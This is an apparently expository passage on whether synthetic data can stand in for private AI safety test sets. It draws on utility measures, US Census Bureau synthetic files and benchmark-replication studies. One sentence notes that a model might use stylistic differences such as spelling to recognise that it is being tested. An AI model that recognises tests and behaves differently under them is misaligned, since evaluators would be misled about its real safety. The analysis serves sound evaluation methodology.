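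$$IO = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w}{u_o - l_o} + \frac{w}{u_s - l_s}\right).$$

This is the shared length as a fraction of each interval, averaged over the two. It is 1 if the intervals are identical, 0 if they only touch, and negative if there is a gap between them.

The model from the previous section failed 16 of 200 private items (8%) and 10 of 200 public ones (5%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 4.2% to 11.8% and 2.0% to 8.0%. They share 3.8 percentage points, which is 50% of the private interval and 63% of the public one. The overlap score is the average of those two shares, 0.56.

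For the model that failed 5.3% of 100,000 private items and 5.0% of 100,000 public ones, the difference is only a tenth as large, but the intervals are so narrow that they no longer meet, and the overlap is −0.10. Overlap measures a difference relative to the sampling error, but a safety decision depends on the size of the difference itself, so an equivalence margin is more useful for comparing failure rates. Drechsler and Haensch also consider overlap meaningless for very large data sets. *Synthesizing geocodes to facilitate access to detailed geographical information* (2018) couldn't use it at all, because its data covered an entire population and the original results had no sampling error.

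Small data sets have the opposite problem. *Utility Evaluation* notes that if one interval contains the other, the overlap is at least 0.5, however wide the outer interval is. Suppose the private interval for a failure rate is 4% to 6%. A tiny synthetic set with an interval of 0% to 40% would have an overlap of 0.53, while a much more informative set with an interval of 5% to 8% would have an overlap of only 0.42.

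### Why agencies need both kinds of check

Synthetic data can have high specific utility for one analysis and still have serious errors elsewhere. Snoke and colleagues synthesised the 1901 census records of 40,857 Edinburgh households with decision trees and with two kinds of regression. They then fitted one model to predict whether the household head had a disability and another to predict the number of rooms in the home. The table gives the pMSE ratio from a decision tree classifier and the median overlap across each model's coefficients.

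| Method of synthesis | pMSE ratio | Overlap, disability model | Overlap, rooms model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Regression on transformed values | 11.2 | 0.95 | −0.53 |
| Regression on raw values | 33.9 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

An agency that checked only the disability model would have chosen regression on transformed values, which did very badly on the number of rooms. Both kinds of regression did well on disability because nearly the same model had generated that variable in the synthetic data. Regression on raw values also produced impossible negative numbers, including for household size, which the disability results did not show.

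Raab and colleagues advise agencies not to tune a synthesis to reproduce a specific analysis. Agencies seldom know which analysis a researcher will finally choose, and even if they do, tuning can hide the faults of that analysis. Suppose income rises with age until 50 and then falls, and a researcher plans to fit a straight line. If the agency also generates incomes from a straight line, the researcher will get the same slope as on the real data. But a plot of the errors will not show the curve, so the researcher will wrongly conclude that a straight line fits the real incomes well.

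General utility can be misleading too, because a few records may matter far more than the rest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 private conversations about medicines come from people who have already taken an overdose. A synthetic set of 1,000 conversations contains none of these but otherwise matches the private set exactly. A classifier that finds only this difference gives a pMSE of about 0.0025. With $k = 11$, that is four times the expected value, within the limit of 10. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers only to those 20 people, its failure rate is 2% on the private set and zero on the synthetic one.

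Conversely, a poor overall match doesn't always lead to poor results. The tutorial *Evaluating privacy and utility of synthetic data* compares two synthetic versions of growth data on 748 boys. One came from simple regression models and included weights as low as −14.5 kg. The other came largely from decision trees and matched the original far better, with a Pearson divergence (a distance calculated from the density ratio) of 0.005 instead of 0.85. But in a regression predicting head circumference, the version with negative weights had the higher average overlap, at 0.93 against 0.76.

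### Do general measures predict specific results?

Agencies rely on general measures, hoping these will predict how accurate the data will be for analyses nobody has tested yet. El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods*, using 30 health data sets of 87 to 44,842 patients. They used three generators: a Bayesian network, a generative adversarial network (a neural network trained to fool a classifier) and a sequence of decision trees. For each data set and generator, they averaged results over 20 synthetic versions.

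The researchers used logistic regression to predict a health outcome. On two standard measures, they compared the accuracy of models built on real data with that of models built on synthetic data. A smaller gap meant higher specific utility. They then checked whether six general measures, including pMSE, ranked the three generators in the same order as these gaps.

All six measures ranked the three generators significantly better than chance. The best was the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the 30 data sets, the test statistic would average 360 for random rankings and equal 420 if every ranking were perfect. The Hellinger distance scored 398 on one measure of accuracy and 409 on the other, while pMSE scored 390 and 394. Combining the rankings from several measures gave almost no improvement over the Hellinger distance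 alone.

This is reasonable evidence that general measures can help an agency choose between generators. It doesn't show whether the best one is good enough, since even three bad generators can be ranked correctly. El Emam and colleagues also chose generators they expected to differ widely in quality, and tested only one kind of task. Replica Analytics, a company El Emam co-founded, partly funded the work.

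### Applying these checks to AI test sets

An evaluator who wants to replace private prompts with synthetic ones can use all of these checks, although text needs some preparation. To check plausibility, someone can read a sample. For conversations about medicines, a pharmacist could judge whether the doses are realistic and whether patients ask such questions.

To measure general utility, the evaluator can use a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The evaluator then trains a classifier to tell private prompts from synthetic ones by their embeddings. Researchers who rebuilt TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, compared embeddings as well as models' scores.

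An embedding often has a thousand numbers or more, which makes chance differences much larger. The baseline also depends on how the synthetic prompts were made. The formula for the expected pMSE applies when the generator was fitted to the private records. Snoke and colleagues show that the expected pMSE doubles when the comparison is between two synthetic sets generated separately from the same original, because both vary by chance. The same applies to prompts written from a description, because they vary independently of the private ones. With 2,000 prompts of each kind and 1,000 numbers per prompt, the expected pMSE would then be about 0.06, a quarter of the maximum, even if both sets came from the same source. The evaluator can avoid this high baseline by reducing the embeddings to a few dimensions, or by measuring how well the classifier does on prompts it hasn't seen.

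A classifier may also tell real data from synthetic data by differences that have little to do with safety. Real users make spelling mistakes and language models rarely do, so spelling alone might be enough to separate the two sets almost perfectly. If the chatbot answers misspelled and corrected questions equally well, this difference doesn't affect its failure rate. The evaluator could correct the spelling in both sets and run the classifier again. But such differences can still matter, because a model might use them to recognise a test.

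The density ratio can show which private prompts are under-represented in the synthetic set, and it can sometimes be used to correct for this. Suppose questions about doses make up 30% of the private set but only 10% of the synthetic one, and a model fails 12% of them and 2% of all other questions. Its failure rate is 5.0% on the private set and 3.0% on the synthetic set. Weighting each synthetic dose question by 3 and each other synthetic question by 70/90 raises the synthetic rate to 5.0%. This works only if dose questions in the two sets are equally hard, and weighting cannot correct for a kind of question that the synthetic set lacks entirely, such as the overdose conversations above.

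To measure specific utility, the evaluator runs several models on both sets and checks whether their failure rates agree within the chosen margins and whether the models rank in the same order. The evaluator should also compare which questions the models fail. A model could fail 5% of the questions in each set by giving wrong doses in one and missing dangerous drug combinations in the other. A developer who used the synthetic set to find problems would then fix the wrong problem.

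The advice against tuning also applies here. An evaluator could generate thousands of prompts and keep only those that make five existing models' failure rates match their rates on the private set. That match would be little evidence that a sixth model's rates would also match. A fairer check would use models that weren't used to choose the prompts.

### Where the comparison with official statistics breaks down

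Users of official synthetic data can often check their conclusions against the real data later. In the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which links census samples to records such as births and deaths, researchers write their code on synthetic extracts, and then they or the study's staff run it on the real data. Snoke and colleagues say that, for the data products they discuss, results for publication almost always come from the original data. The rule of thumb that a pMSE ratio should be below 10 comes from this kind of work. It is a weak basis for deciding whether to release an AI model, especially if nobody will run the private test afterwards.

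A more basic difference is that AI models can learn from the synthetic data. Publishing a synthetic census file doesn't change the population it describes, so if a regression on that file gives nearly the same result as one on the confidential records, it will still do so in ten years. But once developers train on a synthetic test set, their models' scores on it may stop matching their scores on the private set.

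No measure of general utility can detect that a model was trained on the public set, because such measures compare only the prompts. This training made model F in the previous section look far safer than it was, but it would not have changed the pMSE between the two sets. The problem can be detected only by comparing the model's scores on both sets.

Scores on the two sets can mislead even if they continue to match. If the synthetic prompts are close copies of the private ones, training on them may lower a model's failure rate on both sets by the same amount. Neither score would then show how the model responds to questions unlike those it trained on. To measure that, the evaluator would need new private conversations collected after the synthetic set was published.

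## How well has synthetic survey data reproduced confidential results?

In the broadest comparison, *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, US Census Bureau researchers Stanley and Totty (2024) calculated more than 500 statistics on both the bureau's SIPP Synthetic Beta and the confidential file it was made from. Simple summaries mostly matched, but in about a third of the regression results they compared, the synthetic data lost a relationship that was present in the confidential data.

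### How the Census Bureau built the file

In the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), American households report their earnings and benefits. The Census Bureau linked nine groups of respondents, the first from 1984 and the last from 2008, to their tax and social security records. The linked data, which the bureau calls the Gold Standard File, cover about 783,000 people. The bureau couldn't publish the file because the linking created confidentiality problems.

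The synthetic version dates from 2003, and every value has been synthetic since version 7, released in 2018. Staff modelled the variables one after another, as in Reiter's procedure. For each variable, they chose a type of model, the variables to predict it from, and limits on its values. They repeated the process to produce four files.

The users of the Census Bureau's synthetic SIPP file are mostly economists, who have studied earnings gaps, disability insurance, minimum wages and retirement. They have to apply, but the bureau checks only that the file contains what the project needs. In *Synthetic SIPP Data*, the bureau strongly urges them not to publish anything until staff have rerun the analysis on the confidential file, and gives no guarantee that the synthetic data are valid for any research purpose.

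### How closely the results matched

Stanley and Totty measured each error as a percentage of the confidential result. The median error was 8% for descriptive statistics, such as averages and counts, and 24% for regressions. The regression median falls to 12% without one study of disability benefits, so the result depends heavily on which analyses are included.

Errors of this size would matter in a safety test. If a chatbot fails on 5% of private prompts, a relative error of 8% would move the failure rate by 0.4 percentage points. A relative error of 24% would move it by 1.2 points, which is too much if the allowed margin is one point.

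The researchers also compared the conclusions a user would draw from 94 regression coefficients. The synthetic coefficient had the same sign as the confidential one 79% of the time. It led to the same statistical conclusion 63% of the time, meaning that both files showed a significant effect in the same direction or neither showed one.

The confidence intervals agreed less well. The synthetic and confidential intervals overlapped in only 52% of cases, and the synthetic interval contained the confidential estimate in 35%, although synthetic intervals were on average about twice as wide. If the synthesis had added only random error, the synthetic intervals should have contained the confidential estimate nearly every time. Many of the errors must therefore be biases, which shift the estimates from all four synthetic files in the same direction and don't shrink if the agency releases more files.

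Half of the regressions used more than about 380,000 observations, and samples that large make this comparison look worse than it is. Alam and colleagues left interval overlap out of their paper for the same reason, as they had millions of business records.

### Why some analyses failed

The way the bureau built the file plausibly explains most of the failures. The table gives some of Stanley and Totty's results.

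| Result | Confidential file | Synthetic file |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings with an advanced degree, compared with not finishing high school | 328% | 453% |
| Extra earnings per year of schooling, simple regression | 11–13% | 13–16% |
| The same, estimated from quarter of birth | 22% | 11–13%, not significant |
| The same, comparing each person with themselves over time | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Annual survey earnings above zero | 68% | 75% |
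| Fall in earnings after becoming eligible for the Vietnam draft | 11.4% | 11.7% |

Median earnings were nearly identical in the synthetic and confidential files, but means were slightly too high in the synthetic file. Synthesis tends to change extreme values, partly because they are the easiest to recognise, and these values affect the mean more than the median. For example, if one person in a group of 100 goes from earning $1 million to $2 million, the group's mean rises by $10,000 and its median stays the same. Measures of spread were also too high because the random draws used in synthesis add variation.

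*Merged outside data.* To study minimum wages, the researchers added each state's minimum wage to both files. A higher minimum wage raised teenagers' wages in the confidential file but had no significant effect in the synthetic one. The bureau hadn't used minimum wages in the synthesis, so its models didn't preserve the link between minimum wages and earnings.

Like the minimum wage, a language model's responses to synthetic prompts are information the generator never used. The parallel is loose, because a response depends on the prompt's text, whereas the minimum wage was matched to people only by state and year. But the failure rate will still be wrong if the generator drops whatever in the prompts causes the model to fail.

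Economists have long used quarter of birth to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings. Americans born early in the year historically started school older, so they could legally drop out after less schooling. The resulting difference in schooling has little to do with ability. The synthetic file lost the link between quarter of birth and schooling because its education model treated self-reported date of birth as a continuous number, and so couldn't pick up a seasonal pattern.

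*Changes within one person.* The bureau modelled the level of a person's earnings in each period instead of the change since the last one. The model took the previous period's earnings into account, but the average person's synthetic earnings still varied about twice as much from year to year as in the confidential file. Effects estimated from these changes shrank or vanished. In one set of ten estimates of the return to schooling, only one was still positive and significant.

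The same choice explains why too many people had positive annual earnings. In a typical month, the share of people with positive earnings differed by only about one percentage point between the files. But for someone who is out of work all year, a single wrong month makes the annual total positive. If each month has a 2% chance of being wrong, 22% of such people will have positive earnings for the year.

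Synthetic conversations could have a similar fault. Suppose a few users in the private set each pressure the chatbot ten times in a row, while the synthetic set spreads the same number of pressuring messages over many users. A chatbot that gives in only after repeated pressure would fail on the private set but pass on the synthetic one, even though the two sets match message by message.

These explanations are less useful for predicting which analyses will fail. The draft lottery study compares the same men's earnings before and after the lottery, which selected men by exact date of birth. Both features caused problems elsewhere, yet the synthetic file reproduced the result almost perfectly. Stanley and Totty find this encouraging but don't explain it.

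### When real effects disappear

The two files led to different conclusions for 35 of the 94 coefficients. In 31 of these cases, an effect that was significant in the confidential file was not significant in the synthetic one. The synthetic file produced a false effect twice and a significant effect in the wrong direction twice. At most 89 of the coefficients were significant in the confidential file, so more than a third of the significant effects lost significance in the synthetic file.

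False and reversed effects made up only 4% of all coefficients, which Stanley and Totty find reassuring. But they mostly chose well-known relationships, where the confidential file was likely to show an effect. That left few cases where the synthetic file could show an effect that the confidential file did not, so the 4% figure is weak evidence of how often it would do so where no effect exists.

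When synthetic data loses an effect found in the private data, the danger depends on what the evaluator is looking for. Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations are in English and half in Spanish. It fails on 4% of questions from English speakers and 10% of those from Spanish speakers, because Spanish speakers more often ask about medicines bought abroad, a topic it handles poorly. If the synthetic set loses the link between language and type of question, the failure rate is 7% in both languages. The overall rate is right, but the company doesn't learn that its Spanish-speaking users are at greater risk. If the company were instead testing whether new safety training helped, a lost effect would make good training look useless, which is wasteful but less likely to hurt anyone.

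Losing the relationship between two topics can also change the overall failure rate. Suppose 10% of private chatbot conversations mention kidney disease, 10% ask about ibuprofen, which can be harmful for people with kidney disease, and 5% do both. If a synthetic set matches both 10% shares but the topics occur independently, only 1% of its conversations will include both. If the chatbot fails on 60% of these combined cases and on nothing else, its failure rate is 3% on the private set and 0.6% on the synthetic one. If kidney patients had instead learned to avoid ibuprofen and rarely asked about it, the synthetic set would contain too many combined cases and make the chatbot look less safe than it is.

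When synthetic data miss a real effect, a check against the confidential data can reveal it, but only if someone requests the check. The economists Bertrand, Kamenica and Pan used the SIPP files to study couples' incomes. They looked in the synthetic file for a sharp drop in the number of couples at the point where the wife starts to earn more than the husband, and didn't find one. Many researchers would have given up on the idea, but these three had the Census Bureau run the analysis on the confidential file, which showed the drop. An evaluator who finds no failures on a synthetic test set likewise has little reason to ask for a test on the private data.

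### How far do these results generalise?

Stanley and Totty tested only one file, made with one method, and they warn against taking their accuracy figures to represent synthetic data in general. All of their analyses involved earnings. They still consider their results a lower bound on what future synthetic data can achieve.

First, the bureau's method was the state of the art in 2003, but newer methods based on decision trees can be more accurate and are easier to use. In a later chapter, Stanley and Totty add that neural networks and language models look promising, but neither is clearly better than decision trees for surveys of moderate size.

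The second reason is that the confidential data also contain errors, because some people misreport their earnings and others don't answer. The comparison counts every difference between the files as an error in the synthetic one, so it may overstate how far the synthetic results are from the truth. This matters less when a synthetic test set replaces a private one, because the goal is to reproduce the private score. If the private answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, a synthetic set with a perfect key may be the better test, but it will still give a different score.

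### Synthetic business records

The Census Bureau's other main example is the Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, which has 21 million records on business establishments from 1976 to 2000. According to *Towards Unrestricted Public Use Business Microdata*, it was the first file of individual business records made public in the United States when the bureau released it in 2011. The bureau still describes it as experimental.

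The file is only partly synthetic. It keeps each establishment's real industry and leaves out its location, but the payroll, number of employees, and opening and closing years are synthetic. Its makers modelled changes from one year to the next, unlike those who made the SIPP file. Stanley and Totty think the SIPP file might have reproduced changes in a person's data over time more accurately with the same approach.

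Alam and colleagues tested whether other countries could reuse the bureau's program without redesigning it. After considerable work to put Canadian and German business records into a common format, they ran the same code on both. In Canada the program failed to finish for several industries, which held about 7% of the records. In Germany they tried only a handful of industries and called the results preliminary. They dropped the final year because its synthetic data were generally poor.

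An AI evaluator who reuses a generator on a new private set could have the same problem. If the generator can't handle some of the conversations, perhaps because its safeguards block writing about overdoses, the evaluator needs to report what is missing, because those conversations may account for most of the failures.

### The dispute over the American Community Survey

Researchers objected much more strongly when the bureau proposed to replace a file they already had. The American Community Survey is the main source of detailed information on the US population and housing. The bureau publishes a sample of individual responses from it, with some details removed or altered. In May 2021 it told users it planned to replace this sample with fully synthetic data within three years.

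*A Threat to the ACS from the Bureau Itself* objected that synthetic data contain only the relationships their makers put into the model, so they are a poor source of unexpected findings. In the Institute for Family Studies' *IFS Calls on US Census Bureau to Retain ACS As Is*, family researchers complained that the change to the ACS would remove nearly all information about families.

*The shortcomings of synthetic census microdata* (2025) also questions whether the change is necessary. It accepts that growing computing power and private databases are a valid concern, but argues that the only existing study of the survey's public sample did not show a credible way for outsiders to identify respondents. It calls for new research to find specific weaknesses, and then targeted fixes.

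The Census Bureau had planned to protect the American Community Survey with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what an agency publishes. In *Disclosure Avoidance Protections for the American Community Survey* (2022), it said that the science to do this for the whole survey did not yet exist. It was still researching a synthetic file, to be paired with a service for checking results on the confidential data. It argued that this combination could offer finer geographic detail than the existing sample, and promised to consult users before replacing anything.

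In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, US Census Bureau staff Freiman, Totty and Dajani used decision trees to generate a synthetic file and compared it with the internal data on about 1,700 modelled statistics. The existing public sample was too coarse to produce almost 300 of these. For the rest, the synthetic file led to the same statistical conclusion as the internal data 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the public sample.

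This figure and the much lower 63% for the SIPP file come from different questions. The American Community Survey also doesn't follow people over time, so it avoids the analyses on which the SIPP file did worst. The comparison with the existing sample is more useful, because it shows what users would gain or lose by switching. Freiman and colleagues call the decrease small, but wrong conclusions rise from 6% to 10%, an increase of about two-thirds.

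The new method partly addresses the complaint about families. It generates a few important characteristics of household members together, such as the ages of parents and children, but generates the rest separately for each person, so links between family members' other characteristics may be weaker. The complaint about unexpected findings is harder to address with a test like this, because the bureau's staff chose the statistics in advance.

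### The 2026 ban

A policy change has since overtaken the dispute. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), a Department of Commerce order that took effect on 4 June, bars the Census Bureau from using "noise infusion" to protect its statistics. The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to some entries. The bureau must instead publish less detail or, as a last resort, withhold data. The order doesn't mention synthetic data, but the bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) classifies synthetic data as noise infusion.

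The official reason for the ban is that added noise made statistics less accurate and trustworthy. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the bureau's leaders defended the order at a conference in August with anecdotes but no robust research. The ban is therefore weak evidence about how accurate synthetic data are. Jarosz and colleagues expect users to lose a lot of detail under the remaining methods, especially on small and rural communities.

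The bureau's leaders said at the same conference that synthetic data would remain acceptable for some purposes, such as testing code, as long as the final public product wasn't synthetic. That condition rules out the plan to replace the American Community Survey sample with a synthetic file, at least while the order stands. Researchers could perhaps still use such a file to prepare analyses for the bureau to run on the real data.

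The order covers only new products, so the existing SIPP and business files can stay public. The ban would presumably cover new versions, including the differentially private business file that the bureau had been researching. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the leaders say they are not discontinuing any data products.

The change has already delayed the American Community Survey. In August the Census Bureau postponed the one-year estimates for 2025 indefinitely, then released them on 29 October (Census State Data Centers, 2026). The bureau now plans to publish the five-year estimates in January 2027 and expects to finish moving the survey to the permitted methods by 2029 (Census Bureau, 2026).

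The bureau also plans to publish a simulated version of its confidential census file in 2027, along with the tables its new methods would produce from the simulated data. Outside researchers will then be able to measure how much accuracy those methods lose and how well they protect people's privacy, without seeing anyone's real answers.

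## Do newly written test sets give the same scores and rankings?

When a language model writes a new version of a human-written test, models rarely get the same scores on both, usually because the new questions are easier. The ranking of models stays the same more often, especially if the models differ greatly in ability.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of reading, general knowledge and search, so it is only indirect evidence about private safety tests. The one safety-related case is a copy of TruthfulQA that people wrote without help from a language model.

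### Two reading tests rewritten by GPT-4 Turbo

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) rebuilt two reading tests by having GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, write new questions about passages from them. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. For example, in one passage a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the model has to say whether he could still use the guitar. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic with the numbers in a passage.

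The original instructions for human writers worked poorly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones and had the model filter its own output. One researcher then judged that 73% of the model's CondaQA questions and 89% of its DROP questions followed the original guidelines. Sixteen language researchers compared human-written and machine-written questions, and preferred the machine-written ones slightly more often on both tests.

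Five models then answered the questions in both versions. The generated version included only valid questions for which at least two of three people agreed on the answer. CondaQA scores are the percentage of correct answers, and DROP scores measure how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
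|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The DROP gap may be partly because the researchers used only human-written questions for which other people had already written a harder variant. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the selected questions but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full test, nearly its score on the generated ones.

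All five models ranked the same on the human-written and generated versions of DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first, and the rank correlation between the two versions was −0.3, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. The CondaQA result is weak support for this. With about 60 generated questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain much of the change in order.

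The finding that the generated questions were easier is better supported, but the experts' preferences did not reveal it. The generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for the human ones. The researchers think the human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely, which made their questions more varied and harder. A pharmacist who reads synthetic conversations about medicines might also find them all realistic without noticing that they are easier to answer safely than real ones.

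Easier items can bias a safety evaluation in either direction. They make a model look more dangerous when the test measures whether it knows how to make a weapon, and safer when the test measures whether it recognises harmful requests.

### Company chatbots and search engines

A retrieval-augmented system finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared human and synthetic questions for such systems on four collections. Two collections belonged to Pegasystems, a software company, and came with real questions that people had asked its internal chatbots, which makes them unusually close to the private conversations an evaluator might want to replace. Each collection had 94 to 100 human questions and 100 that GPT-4o wrote from the documents.

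The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of systems, $C$ is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order, and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

One experiment kept the language model fixed and varied the retrieval settings. The four systems passed at most one, five or ten passages to the model, and one of them also dropped the requirement that passages be similar to the question. The rankings mostly agreed, with tau averaging 0.84 across the four collections on one measure of word overlap with the correct answer and 0.67 on two other measures of similarity to it. Four systems form only six pairs, so a tau of 0.67 means that the tests disagreed about one pair. The ranking was also fairly easy to reproduce, because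 systems that received more text usually did better on both kinds of question.

The other experiment fixed the retrieval settings and compared five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. Here the rankings often disagreed, and tau was negative for some combinations of collection and measure. An evaluator who relied on the synthetic questions could therefore have chosen the wrong model.

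van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The synthetic questions were mostly simpler and more specific than the real ones, which were often vague. GPT-4o had also written the synthetic questions and answers, which may have favoured models with a similar style. Style mattered less in the retrieval experiment because every system used the same language model.

In the Pegasystems collections, the human test may also have favoured models that write like the chatbots, because an expert made its reference answers by editing the chatbots' own responses. But the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use the reference answers, so the questions probably contributed to the disagreement. The researchers ran no significance tests, and with five models and about 100 questions per collection, some of the reversals could be due to chance.

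Results for search engines are similar. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used a public collection of 82 queries, 51 written by people and 31 by language models. Human experts and GPT-4 had both graded how relevant the retrieved passages were. The researchers could therefore examine the effects of synthetic queries and synthetic grades separately.

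Systems tended to score higher on the synthetic queries. Replacing human grades with GPT-4's had a larger effect, raising scores by an estimated 0.21 on a common 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality. The researchers also found that the synthetic collection overrated systems built on language models, especially those related to the model that had made the queries or grades. But the extra increase that GPT-4's grades gave GPT-based systems was only 0.03 on one measure and not statistically significant on the other. The systems' rankings were less affected than their scores.

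### Questions written from documents

Majurski and Matuszek (2025) report more favourable results in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. Their program splits a document into sections and prompts a language model to list the topics in each. The model then writes one difficult question per topic, with the correct answer and a justification. The researchers call this grounding because the answer should come from the document instead of the model's memory.

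They tried the program on twelve existing data sets of human-written questions about short passages. Thirteen models answered both these questions and the generated ones. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' results on the two sets, for questions generated by some of the individual models and for a mixture of questions from five models.

| Writer of the questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
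|---|---|---|
| Five models together | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The 0.91 is the paper's headline result. Agreement was much lower for open-ended questions, which are closer to a conversation with a chatbot. These figures are rough because they come from only thirteen models. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the 0.61 runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

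The choice of model to write the test made a large difference, and more capable models didn't always write better tests. GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its multiple-choice questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Longer questions tended to be easier, perhaps because the extra detail pointed towards the answer.

Llama 4 Maverick reworded most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, and wrote the incorrect options for the multiple-choice version. It was also the best model at writing multiple-choice questions. Its changes to the human questions could have inflated that result, but Majurski and Matuszek had two other models do the rewording and found little difference.

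They also rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a public test of academic knowledge, from free textbooks. The rank correlation with the original was 0.83. They checked 120 of the generated items by hand and found a faulty question or answer in 9 of them (7.5%). That error rate is tolerable for ranking models whose scores are far apart. It would be a serious problem in a safety test that allows at most 5% failures, because errors in the answer key could outnumber the real failures.

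*YourBench* (2025) describes a similar tool, which rebuilt seven subjects of the older test MMLU from a few Wikipedia pages each. When the researchers averaged each model's scores over the subjects, the rank correlation with the original was 1.00. Across all 56 combinations of eight models and seven subjects, it was only 0.30. The second figure is lower partly because a subject that was hard in the original could be easy in the copy. Averaging over subjects removes this problem and some of the chance variation. But someone who wants to know which chatbot handles overdoses worst needs an accurate ranking within that topic.

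Unlike most generated tests, the MMLU copy was harder than the original. Invalid questions may be one cause, since human judges found about 15% of the tool's questions on other documents invalid. Contamination may be another, since MMLU had been public for years. If contamination raised models' scores on the original, even an equally difficult copy would have looked harder.

### A library benchmark with matching rankings and different scores

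*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tested whether machine-written benchmarks can reproduce rankings from human-written data. It contains 62,899 short texts, each written by one of 25 language models from a specification of details such as subject, genre and audience. The models tested were embedding models, and a simple classifier used their embeddings to predict each text's subject.

Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models on SHELF and on two sets of real library material. The SHELF ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and 0.77 with the ranking on a set of catalogue records. The rankings on the two real sets were closer to each other, with a correlation of 0.96.

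The scores were very different. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained and tested on the same kind of text, scored 0.88 on SHELF, 0.51 on the Gutenberg passages and 0.56 on the catalogue records. One reason is that 19% of SHELF texts name their own subject in the first 200 words, compared with 6% of the Gutenberg passages. Deleting words that name the subject hardly changed the ranking and lowered the average score on SHELF by about 3 points, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

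SHELF is better designed than most of these comparisons because Bommarito set the criteria for success before running three of its four subject tasks. A task passed if the rank correlation was at least 0.6 and its 95% confidence interval lay above zero. At least three of the four tasks had to pass against both real sets, and all four did. The tasks reuse the same texts and models, so their results are not independent.

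The SHELF result is only a loose test of Majurski and Matuszek's claim, because the SHELF texts were not grounded in real documents and embedding models don't answer questions. But it shows that a benchmark can help choose between models even when its scores are of little use for predicting how accurate those models will be in practice. Bommarito warns libraries not to use SHELF scores to predict accuracy on their own catalogues.

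### Why some rankings carry over and others don't

Grounding alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its CondaQA questions about real passages, and GPT-4o wrote the Pegasystems questions from real documents, yet the rankings changed in both cases. The SHELF texts came from lists of labels, but their rankings were similar to those from real material. Grounding probably still helps a model write correct answers.

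The spread of ability among the models matters more. Suppose a synthetic set shifts each model's score by a different amount, unrelated to its private score. Let $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviation of the models' private scores and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of the shifts. The linear correlation between private and synthetic scores is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

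If $\sigma_e$ is 3 points, the correlation is 0.98 when the models range from very weak to very strong ($\sigma_a$ of 15 points) but 0.55 when they are all similar ($\sigma_a$ of 2 points), even though the synthetic set is equally accurate in both cases.

A high correlation can therefore come from including some very weak models. Majurski and Matuszek's thirteen models ranged from one with 3 billion parameters to leading commercial models of early 2025. When Bommarito left out the three weakest embedding models, the correlation with the catalogue records fell from 0.77 to 0.66 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.93). The choice of models had a larger effect in a comparison of two tasks within SHELF, where the rank correlation was 0.45 for the first nine models, all small, and 0.82 for the full set.

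*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scores predicted from other benchmarks rather than from synthetic questions. The predictions put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart, but were less reliable when near-ties were included. In safety work the important comparisons are often close, such as between versions of a model before and after a round of safety training. An evaluator should therefore test a stand-in on models about as similar as the ones it will compare.

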